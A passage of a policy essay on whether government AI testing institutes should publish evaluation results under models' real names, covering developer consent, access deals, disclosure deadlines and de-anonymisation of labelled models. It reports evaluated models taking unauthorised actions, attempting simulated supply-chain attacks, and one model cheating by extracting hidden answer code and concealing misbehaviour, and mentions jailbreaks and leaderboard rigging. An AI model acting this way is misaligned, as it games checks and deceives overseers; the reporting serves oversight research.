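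A consent rule works only where the institute needs something from the developer. It therefore lets a company that keeps its model private veto a public report on the model's weaknesses, but gives no such veto to a company that shares its model with everyone. If most open-weight models come from abroad and most closed models come from the institute's own country or an ally, the rule looks much like favouritism, even if nobody intended it.

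An institute could treat companies fairly by giving every developer a veto over being named, including developers whose models it has downloaded. But the public would then have even less information.

#### Checks by outsiders

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted that the inner workings of some models may never be explainable and concluded that governments should concentrate on testing what the models produce. If governments are to rely on tests instead of an understanding of how models work, other people need to be able to check the tests.

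Naming models lets outsiders check some of an institute's results. Ilott and Leung announced in November 2024 that the British institute was releasing dozens of its evaluations through Inspect, its free testing software. A university that knows the model and version can run those evaluations and compare its scores with the institute's. It can't check the private tests, but a close match on the public ones would be some reason to trust the rest.

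#### What about promises?

A strict naming rule conflicts with any promise of confidentiality the institute has already made to get access. Breaking that promise would be wrong and possibly unlawful. To follow the rule, the institute would have to stop making such promises, and some developers might then refuse to share their models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute would solve this through legislation compelling companies to provide models, training data and documentation, perhaps as a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. It also wants the national institute and regulators to be able to block unsafe releases, because it considers testing without such powers meaningless. An institute with a legal right of access would not need to offer confidentiality in exchange. The government has not adopted this proposal. In August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but did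 not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Naming only by agreement

The British government has usually defended confidentiality in a sentence or two. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

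Narayan did not mention consent, but officials could hardly apply his test without asking the company, which usually knows best what would damage it commercially. In South Korea, Kim Myung-joo's rule explicitly lets the company refuse publication or ask for a label.

#### Access is a favour

Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the AI Security Institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute therefore has to ask developers for what it says it needs for good tests: a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual training to avoid harm, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access for fine-tuning, which means giving the model extra training. It also wants the results of the company's internal tests and regular technical discussions with the people who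 know the model best.

No ordinary customer can buy all this access. An institute that had to rely on purchased access would probably underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and would learn about it only after release. Defenders of consent therefore argue that withholding some names from the public is justified because it leaves officials better informed and perhaps makes models safer.

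A simpler argument doesn't depend on predicting how companies would react. Suppose the developer of Alder, one of the invented models used earlier, gives the institute an unreleased version on the written condition that the institute won't name it. The institute should keep its word, even if it would lose nothing by breaking it. OpenAI, for example, confirms in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that terms on confidentiality and publication govern its work with outside testers.

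This is a good reason to honour an agreement, but it doesn't help decide what the agreement should contain. An institute could insist from the start on the right to name the model in its published results once the model is released.

#### Unreleased models are trade secrets

Rivals and investors would like to know that a new model exists, when it will be released and what it does well. To protect this information, the AI Security Institute gives each main company and each pre-release test its own code name. It also divides its staff into groups and limits each group's access to what its members need to know.

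The case for secrecy is strongest before release, when the developer has a legitimate interest in it and the public loses little because it can't use the model yet. Much of that case disappears at launch, when the company publishes the name on its own website. Some of it may remain if, for instance, a score comes from a version without safeguards that the company never intends to sell. The company might fairly object to seeing its product's name beside that score. But the institute could describe the version it tested, as the British institute did when it reported on an early version of o1.

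#### Private findings may lead to quicker fixes

The AI Security Institute also wants to be a "constructive partner" to developers, for example by telling them about specific attacks so they can strengthen their safeguards. When Narayan declined to discuss Grok, he said the institute works with companies on improvements when it finds vulnerabilities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents close collaboration with developers as one of its main responses to AI risks.

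Confidentiality might help testers because engineers can speak frankly about what is broken if they don't expect it to be published. A company may volunteer its own failed tests, or let testers probe a part of the system it is worried about. If it expects a hostile headline, its lawyers and press officers will want to be involved, and everything will take longer.

However, most of these benefits require only that the developer hears about a weakness first. The institute can report it privately, wait for the fix and then publish the finding with the model's name. The argument supports permanent anonymity only if the prospect of later publicity would make companies less candid. It might, but it could also persuade a slow company to fix the weakness sooner.

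#### A score can look like a certificate

Ilott and Leung warned that the British institute's tests are not "government safety certificates". The institute thinks the science is too young for an outside evaluator to give confident assurances that any system is safe. But a reader who sees a government's name, a product's name and a score of 92% may well take the result as official approval. A low score could look like official condemnation, even if it came from testers setting up the software badly.

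AI companies have a similar worry. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the British institute but object that its tests are not standardised with those of its American counterpart. The same model could therefore look safe in one institute's tests and unsafe in the other's. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, describes outside testing as still relatively new and says it supplements a company's internal safety work but can't replace it.

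Misreading is a real danger, but a consent rule is an odd way to address it. Developers with bad scores have the most reason to refuse, so the public would see mainly the results that look most like certificates. If misreading is the main worry, an institute should either replace names with labels, even when every developer is happy to be named, or print names with prominent warnings, and neither option requires consent.

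#### Young companies at home

A country trying to build its own AI industry may have another reason for caution. Suppose its government ranks a new domestic model beside one from a much richer American company. The domestic model does badly, buyers remember the ranking, and the domestic developer loses the income and user feedback it needed to improve. When it releases a much better version two years later, its potential customers have already built their systems around the American model.

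Economists call this the infant-industry argument. Governments normally use it to defend tariffs and subsidies, but here the protection would be an unpublished score.

No institute seems to have said openly that it withholds names to protect local companies. The South Korean institute's promise to help domestic companies compete comes fairly close, as does the Japanese working group's fear of obstructing a particular organisation's business. An institute that said so plainly would be admitting that it had kept quiet about a dangerous product because the product was local, which is probably why none has. The argument is more defensible as a case for delay, for example giving a new company its results privately and a year to fix what is wrong. It gives no reason to protect an established company or a foreign one.

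### Letting the developer publish

Developers can publish an institute's findings in their own system cards, which name the model but leave the developer in control of what is published. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private testing groups, and that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", giving the o3 card as an example. OpenAI has also said that the institutes' results inform its own review of models, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

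This has advantages. A card can come out on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model, and the developer can explain next to each weakness what it has done about it. The institute doesn't have to break any confidences. But OpenAI decides what is possible and relevant.

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a developer can control:

| Date in 2025 | What the public could learn |
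|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released the model without a safety report. |
| 9 April | Google had still not answered questions about whether the British or American institute had tested it. |
| 28 April | Google expanded the card to 17 pages and mentioned "third-party external testers", but did not identify them. |
| 29 August | A Google DeepMind spokesperson confirmed in a press statement that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5. |

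The April dates come from Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) and from TIME. In the expanded card, Google concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Readers could not tell how much of this assessment came from outside testers, or whether any of those testers worked for a government.

The August confirmation followed an open letter from British lawmakers to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, published it as *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). The lawmakers pointed out that Google had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to disclose "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in testing. They said that calling an early release "experimental" did not excuse Google from its obligations. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its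 testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

The public learned only after five months and a complaint from lawmakers that a government body had tested a model already in wide use. The statement that Fortune quoted included none of the institute's findings.

Google controlled when the card appeared, how long it was, whether it identified the testers and what it included from their work. The institute apparently left the announcement of its own tests to the company. The exchange over Gemini 3 the following January was similar. An MP could cite Google DeepMind's cooperation as a known fact, while the minister refused to discuss any other developer's. The developer seems to control whether its cooperation stays secret, and can disclose it whenever that is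 convenient.

The 2026 cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable included more about the British institute's findings, but readers still can't know what the companies left out.

An access agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the card to name the institute and include a summary in the institute's own words. It could also let the institute publish a correction if the card misrepresents its findings. The developer would control the rest of the card and would have agreed to these terms before anyone knew the results. That would be a sort of consent that the developer could not withdraw after a bad score.

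### Details that would help an attacker

Some information should stay secret whatever the developer thinks. The AI Security Institute points out that its staff know how to misuse AI systems, draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards. Even if a developer agreed to the publication of a working method for getting weapons advice out of its model, the institute should not publish it, because the risk would fall on other people.

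Narayan's phrase "commercial and security sensitivities" combines two concerns that justify withholding different things. Suppose an institute finds that Birch, another of the invented models, will answer 80 of 100 dangerous biology questions when the user adds a certain paragraph to the prompt. A full account would include the model's name, the score, the questions and answers, and the added paragraph.

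An attacker would want the paragraph most and the answers second. If the institute publishes the paragraph but calls the model "Model B", the attacker can try the paragraph on every model on the market, which might take an afternoon. If the institute publishes Birch's name and score but withholds the paragraph, the attacker still has to find a method. An anonymous label would therefore protect Birch's developer much better than it would protect the public. For most results, the security argument supports removing the dangerous content and keeping the name.

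Criminals could perhaps use named scores to find the model that is best at hacking, but they hardly need a government report for that, because developers advertise their models' abilities at every launch.

#### An unfixed weakness in a deployed model

The name itself is sensitive in one case, when a model is already in public use and has an unusual weakness that its developer hasn't fixed yet. If Birch is such a model, attackers who read "Birch gives way easily" learn which model to target. They may find the method themselves within days, particularly if thousands start looking at once.

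Naming a model gives attackers useful information only if its weakness is unusual. The British institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so knowing that a particular model has one barely helps an attacker. But the name of the system whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes would have helped an attacker while that system was on sale and unrepaired.

Security researchers have long faced the same problem with flaws in ordinary software. They tell the developer privately, set a deadline, and publish when the flaw is fixed or the deadline has passed. An institute could do the same, which would keep the model's name secret for weeks or months rather than permanently.

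The deadline matters because, if the rule protected the name until the developer fixed the weakness, a developer could stay anonymous forever by doing nothing. The Commons science committee asked whether any developers had declined to make changes, and a detailed answer could reveal which models still have weaknesses. Those models are the most dangerous to name on the day of the test, but probably also the most important to name eventually.

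The convention is also harder to follow for AI models than for ordinary software. Developers can rarely prove that they have fixed a jailbreak, because a slightly reworded version may still work, so somebody has to decide what counts as fixed. With an open-weight model, the developer can release an improved version but can't recall the copies already downloaded. Waiting for every copy to become safe would mean waiting for ever, and people running the old version would not know to replace it. The AI Security Institute has said that it is still working out how to share findings with the developers themselves when national security is involved. If the institute can't tell a developer exactly what is wrong, it can't fairly hold the developer to a deadline.

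### Four questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about principle. Someone who believes that a public body owes its findings to the public won't care much that a company would prefer privacy, and someone who puts great weight on keeping agreements won't be moved by a buyer's curiosity. But both sides also rely on claims about what would happen, and evidence could show that some of these are wrong:

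- Would developers stop giving institutes access if their models were named against their wishes? If they would, a naming rule could leave an institute testing only what it can buy or download. If they wouldn't, the case for consent loses its most practical argument.
- Do anonymised labels really hide which model is which, and how much do readers lose because of them? A label that any expert can see through gives the developer little protection and still leaves ordinary buyers in the dark.
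- Does naming a model change what its developer fixes or what its users do? If a private report gets the same repair just as quickly, and buyers ignore the scores anyway, publication achieves less than its supporters hope.
- Are the results sound enough to attach to a named product? If a model's score depends heavily on which institute ran the test and how, printing its name could mislead buyers and wrong the company.

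## Whether publishing against a developer's wishes would cost the institute its access

The main practical argument for developer consent is the prediction that if an institute publishes an unwelcome result under a model's real name, the developer will refuse to share its next model, and other developers who read the report may do the same.

Developers also benefit from a test, so they have to weigh that benefit against the risk of a damaging report. Suppose Alder's developer values a pre-release test at 10, for the early warning of weaknesses and the good relations with government, and would lose 30 from a damaging report that named Alder. If it puts the chance of such a report at one in five, it expects to lose 6 and grants access. Then the institute publishes a harsh report about Birch. Alder's developer raises its estimate to one in two, expects to lose 15, and refuses. But if the institute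 could buy access after the launch and do half the damage then, refusing would save the developer only 7.5, which is less than the test is worth to it, so it should still grant access.

So the prediction depends heavily on what the institute can do without permission.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer has the least leverage over an institute when it publishes the weights of all its models, because it has little access to withhold. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do without human help, marks each of its evaluation reports "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of these reports, and the three marked "No company involvement" are all about DeepSeek or Qwen models. OpenAI publishes the weights of some models but keeps its best ones closed, so it could respond to a harsh report on gpt-oss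 by withholding its next flagship from the institute.

If an institute buys access to a closed model, the developer may still object to publication under its terms of use. OpenAI, at least, told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who run their own tests on a released model may publish without its approval. But these evaluators get the model only after its release, and with its safety filters on.

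The prediction is most plausible where the institute needs access it can't buy. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model, and the deepest access was to a version without the usual training to avoid harm. OpenAI also gave the British institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of the monitoring models, which made weak points easier to find.

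An annoyed developer could limit an institute's access without refusing it outright. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave an outside tester was more than two weeks. It could cut that to three days, or withhold the monitoring design, and still truthfully announce that government experts had tested the model.

### After the unflattering British reports

AISI's reports of August and September 2026 come closest to testing the prediction. In August the institute attributed most of the unauthorised actions in its tests to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, while OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

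The company that fared worse was the one that withheld its model, which fits the prediction. But the White House had reportedly asked both companies to delay British testing, and if that request reached Anthropic before the launch, resentment isn't needed to explain the omission. Access was also reportedly restored after 17 days, which seems more consistent with a government review than with retaliation by the company.

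OpenAI's cooperation is ambiguous as well. It may have agreed to the Astra test before the August report came out. The August report was also easier to accept than its headline suggested, because AISI took some of the blame. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI promised tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring in its own tests.

The September report on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks gave OpenAI more to dislike. Astra had looked better behaved than its predecessor in another simulation, with 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. So AISI spoiled what could have been good publicity for the company. How OpenAI treats the institute before its next big launch will be better evidence than Astra was, because OpenAI will know what AISI wrote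 last time.

Earlier cases are also some evidence against the prediction. After the critical 2024 findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, Anthropic still gave the British institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, as the Future of Life Institute recorded. It also gave the British institute later versions of Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept sharing models after the lukewarm report on o1.

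The named reports of spring 2026 are weaker evidence, because a high hacking score partly advertises the model, and its developer might be happy to see it published. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Avoiding publications that developers could object to is evidently not enough on its own to secure access. South Korea's institute had published almost nothing of that kind, yet by August 2026 it had tested no model before release.

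### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google didn't share Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI until the model was available to the public. This is the best-documented delay in access, and it had no obvious connection with an institute's publications. By early 2025 AISI had published two reports that named models, and those models were from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In early April Google told Fortune (2025) that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. In August it told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the public release on 25 March. Google explained the missing safety report by saying that the release was "experimental", an explanation PauseAI traces to a remark to TechCrunch on 3 April, but it doesn't appear to have given a reason for the late access.

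Campaigners treated this as a broken promise, but Google could have kept its Seoul pledge by announcing in March that no government had tested the model. Under the pledge's wording, its months of silence are harder to defend than the late access.

The two sides may also have meant different things by "release". According to the Future of Life Institute, Google reported that its outside testers had three to five weeks of access to a version labelled "Preview 05-06", with safety filters switched off. If the label is a date, that version appeared six weeks after the first public version. Google still called the work pre-deployment testing. A company that doesn't count an experimental version or a preview as deployment can let the public use a model and still say that outsiders tested it before deployment. An access agreement could prevent this by defining release as the first day the public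 can use any version.

A few months after the lawmakers' letter, Google shared Gemini 3 with the institute before launch. If the criticism affected access at all, it seems to have helped. But it came from Parliament and campaigners, and a company may react differently if the institute itself embarrasses it.

### The reports that nobody saw

All this evidence comes from reports that institutes chose to publish. Perhaps developers kept cooperating because the institutes had already removed whatever would have made them stop. If an institute drops a damaging paragraph to protect next year's access, the public can't tell, and its good relations with the developer then look like proof that publishing doesn't put access at risk.

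OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that some findings remain internal because the evaluators prefer it, and gave certain tests by the American and British institutes as examples. If OpenAI is right, developers aren't always the obstacle to publication. Security is one likely reason for the evaluators' preference. Another is that an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may come to share the company's preferences without being asked.

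A missing evaluation does not necessarily mean that a developer cut off an evaluator's access because of an earlier report. METR published no evaluation of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, METR had early access to the model but was short of capacity and busy with a longer joint project.

The evidence is also narrow, since nearly all the unflattering British reports that name a model are about Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies had chosen to work with the institute before it began naming models. Companies that care less about their reputation for safety might stop working with it after the first bad headline, or might never have started.

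To find out whether institutes soften their reports, somebody would have to compare what they tell developers in private with what they publish. A parliamentary committee or a national audit office could do this in confidence and report only how often the two differed.

### What outside evaluators have signed

Private evaluators face the same problem and have been more open about the terms of their access. METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

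METR now publishes detailed reports that name the models, but it sometimes needs the developer's approval to do so. Its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 each begin with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". According to OpenAI, the terms for GPT-5 were similar. Results from before the release needed OpenAI's prior approval, and METR then published its full report.

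In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone after the review, and it could freely publish anything that relied only on information now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

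The report that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. So a company with a veto doesn't always use it, although the public sees only the reports that companies approve.

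Other developers described their terms to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 or in its 2026 survey:

| Developer | What evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Their own tests of a released model, freely; results from before release, with approval |
| Anthropic (2026) | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | No independent publication listed; the company writes a summary and has the final say on its model card |
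| xAI (2025) | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai (2025) | Their findings, without approval, once the model is out |

Z.ai's terms are the most generous, though it probably gives up little by offering them. It releases its models' weights, so it could hardly stop anyone from testing the models and publishing the results. Also, the tester it named was a Chinese state body.

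The survey also gave companies the option of promising in advance to print an independently written report in the model card without redactions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not select it.

Review clauses seem to make developers more willing to share private information. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine private evidence about whether each company could keep its own AI agents under control. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve which of its non-public evidence became public. An institute could reasonably accept such a clause for internal documents, but it has less reason to accept one for the score or the model's name.

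### Standards for independent evaluators

Since 2025, several groups have proposed standards for outside testing, mostly about who should test and how much testers should see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence, "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives guidance on testing capabilities and safeguards. In *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions set out eight principles for audits, including independence, rigour and access to information. Auditors now often have access only to the public interface and can rarely examine training data.

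The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or if the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Companies must give evaluators enough time, information and computing power, as well as access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of these provisions includes no right for them to publish.

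According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian guidance for the institutes' own network recommends maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". The examples of what to withhold are test questions about weapons or cyber-attacks and details of jailbreaks. They do not include a model's name.

### Agreeing the rules before the test

Case-by-case consent lets a developer see its model's score before deciding whether the institute can publish it. If the institute fixed its publication terms in advance, the developer could still refuse to take part, but it would have to decide before the institute had any results. Developers of the worst models could still refuse, since their own tests might give them a fair idea of the results, though they wouldn't know exactly what the institute would find.

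#### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has had one such rule for years. It tests the accuracy of face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) forbids anonymous participation. NIST tells each company its results and publishes all of them with the company's name. A company can withdraw without any public record only until NIST receives its software.

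NIST protects the software as confidential business information and won't share it without written permission. A company that quotes its results must add that NIST doesn't endorse its product. These terms keep the product secret while making its score public. People who argue for confidentiality in AI testing often don't distinguish between keeping a product secret and keeping its score secret.

Developers have continued to take part in the test despite the rule. By the twenty-first update of one part of the programme, NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update. NIST later renamed the tests but kept the procedures for taking part, and companies from India and South Korea were still joining in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

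AI developers have weaker reasons than face recognition companies to accept being named. A good NIST ranking helps a company sell face recognition software, while an AI company with millions of customers gains little from a government report on how well its model resists jailbreaks. A face recognition company can also submit a new algorithm every four months and soon replace a poor result. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) lists only two algorithms per developer in its current edition. An AI developer might wait much longer to be retested. NIST's experience shows that companies will volunteer for tests that always name them, but only when they badly want the result.

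#### Publication after release, with a right of reply

The institute could promise to keep a model's name secret until launch and reserve the right to publish afterwards. The developer would see the findings early and have, say, 30 days to correct errors, identify trade secrets and write a reply for the institute to print. If the developer missed the deadline, the institute would publish anyway.

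METR's informal understanding with OpenAI already resembles this, but the contract let OpenAI block more than the understanding did. Writing the understanding into the contract would remove that difference. A developer that wants only to protect its secrets should find this easy to accept, and an objection would suggest that it wants to block other things too.

The obvious danger is that institutes would compete for access. A developer that dislikes the British institute's terms could give its model only to the American institute, which publishes little about American models, and still claim that a government had tested it. A common rule across the international network would prevent this.

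#### A public note when a company declines

Naming companies that refuse a test, as the Commons science committee proposed, would make refusing less attractive. In the earlier example, Alder's developer refused because it expected to lose 15 from a test and gain only 10. If it would also lose 6 from news of the refusal, it would do better to take the test and accept a net loss of 5.

The note would have to give the reason accurately. "Declined" should mean that the institute asked for a particular version by a particular date and the company said no. If the institute was too busy, as METR was with GPT-5.5, or if another government told the company to wait, the note should record that instead. Otherwise a company might suffer for a decision it didn't make.

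#### A legal duty

A legal duty to provide access would remove most of the bargaining over it, and the European Union's power to demand models comes close to such a duty. Of the three US states with comparable laws, Illinois requires independent audits of AI developers but California and New York do not, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The Illinois bill passed the state's lower house 110 to 0 with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

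That support suggests developers can accept compulsory disclosure when their rivals face it too. But they weren't agreeing to have test scores published. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company complies with the law's safety requirements, including its own published safety framework. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models above a computing-power threshold. The company hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

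Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The company does its own redacting, so the effect of these limits depends largely on whether state officials challenge it.

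The Act also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when it deploys a new model. Google would find it difficult to maintain its silence over Gemini 2.5 Pro under that rule, though a company could apparently describe the evaluators' role without identifying them.

The Act keeps dangerous incidents more private. Companies must report them to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2029 state officials will publish an annual account of the incidents they have reviewed, which the Act requires them to anonymise.

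## How well anonymised labels protect developers and inform readers

Whether anonymised labels are a good compromise between naming models and saying nothing about them depends on how easily outsiders can identify the models, and on how useful a score is to readers who don't know which model it belongs to.

### Matching labels to names

Suppose an institute reports on five models under the labels A to E, and readers know that the five are Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elder. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the names to the labels. If readers also know that Alder is by far the strongest, Alder must be the label with the top score, and 24 ways remain. If a public benchmark ranks the other four in the same order as the institute's test, readers can use it to narrow the 24 ways to one without any leaked information.

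The last step can go wrong when models are closely matched, because two tests may rank them differently. If Cedar and Damson are nearly tied, a careful reader can't tell which is which, but has still identified the other three.

Anonymised labels hide a bad score from customers better than from rival developers, because an institute normally gives each developer the findings on its own model. Alder's developer can use those findings to identify its own row, which leaves 24 ways to match the other labels to models. If Alder's and Birch's developers share their findings with each other, six ways remain.

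Small details can also help readers identify a model. If Model D is missing from the tests that use images, it may be a model that can't read them. If the labels stay the same throughout a report, a reader who identifies a model in one test also learns its results in all the others. The institute could use new labels for each test, but then readers couldn't see whether the model with the weakest safeguards was also the best at hacking.

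### A list beside a labelled report

A list of tested models without scores and a report with scores but no names can reveal a lot together, even though each may reveal little alone. South Korea's institute published both within about a month in 2026: a list of 42 models in May and a joint report on models A, B and C in June, as 이 reported.

If all three labelled models are on a list of 42 models, there are 42 × 41 × 40 = 68,880 ways to match names to the labels. If the report describes A and B as large closed models and C as a large open-weight one, and eight models on the list fit the first description and ten fit the second (both numbers are invented), 8 × 7 × 10 = 560 ways remain. If half the models in each group came out after the tests, the number falls to 60, and results on a public benchmark might then be enough to identify all three.

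For Models A and B in the international network's language tests, whose names the report gave, there were only two possibilities.

An institute that wants its labels to keep models anonymous should therefore check each labelled report against everything else it has published. It could also leave out the descriptions, but readers need them to interpret the scores.

### Recognising a model by its writing

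A report is more convincing if it quotes what a model wrote, but models have recognisable styles, so quotations may help readers identify an anonymised model. A table of scores doesn't reveal a model's style because it contains none of the model's own words.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the difference between models was in vocabulary. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Even after the researchers shuffled the words in each response, a classifier was right 88.9% of the time.

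Paraphrasing gives little protection. When another model had reworded the responses, a classifier trained on reworded text still identified the original model with 91.4% accuracy. One-paragraph summaries lowered this to 58.1%. An institute that wants to protect a name would do better to summarise a transcript than to reword it, though readers then have to trust the summary. Closely related models were also harder to tell apart. With four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

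Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so anyone who can recognise the models can rig the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that simple word counts could identify most of the 22 models it covers with over 95% accuracy. Mathematics, coding, harmful requests and questions in languages other than English worked best, and institutes use all of these in their tests. However, each detector was trained on 50 of the target model's answers to one prompt, along with answers from other models. An outsider would need to know the institute's question to do the same, and institutes keep many of their questions private.

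Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a detector partly on imitations of the model they wanted to find. When given two answers, one from that model, the detector chose correctly 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The classifier in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) correctly classified 22 to 30 of every 30 real answers from the Arena website, though the test involved only three models.

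A cruder way to identify an anonymised model is to ask it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this method on Chatbot Arena and traced 64 private models to 10 providers, while another 14 remained unidentified. Readers of a report can't question the model, but an institute should at least check that the model doesn't state its identity in a published transcript.

Most of this research assumes a known list of candidates, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) did not use one in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five leading models to name the author of each text. The best three models named the right company for more than 97% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for no more than 35% of the texts by models from the other eight companies.

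The models tested could rarely name the exact model that wrote a text. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the correct company. This gives developers limited protection, because identifying the company is enough to identify the model if only one of the company's models fits the description in a report.

A label can also damage the reputation of a company whose model the institute never tested. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, perhaps because the developers had trained those models on Claude's output. If an institute quoted one of these models under a label, readers might blame Anthropic. Anthropic could deny that the model was Claude, but couldn't prove it without help from the institute or the real developer.

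Styles may also be converging. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which model had polished an academic paper's abstract. The classifier was right about 80% to 90% of the time with two models and about 60% with four. The task was hard because polishing existing text leaves less room for a model's own style than writing from scratch.

#### Records of what an agent did

An agent's actions can identify the model even if the institute removes all the text the model wrote. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 14 models clicked, scrolled and typed on Wikipedia and Amazon. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, ranged from 45% for the hardest model to identify to 96% for the easiest. Timing was the most useful clue, but adding random delays gave little protection once the researchers had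 retrained the classifier on records that included them.

The classifier did little better than guessing when the researchers changed the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data. An outsider would therefore need records of the candidate models working in the institute's own harness, which are easier to produce if the institute releases its testing software. Removing the model's name from the agent's own account may not be enough to hide its identity. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) distinguished 15 models with about 90% accuracy from agents' behaviour and the names they gave, and behaviour still provided clues when agents were told to lie about their names.

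None of these teams tried to identify the anonymised models in an institute's report. That could be harder, because the institute may have tested a version without safeguards, which outsiders can't get, and may publish only a few lines of text. But the research suggests that readers could use long quotations and detailed logs to identify a labelled model, at least if it comes from one of the best-known developers.

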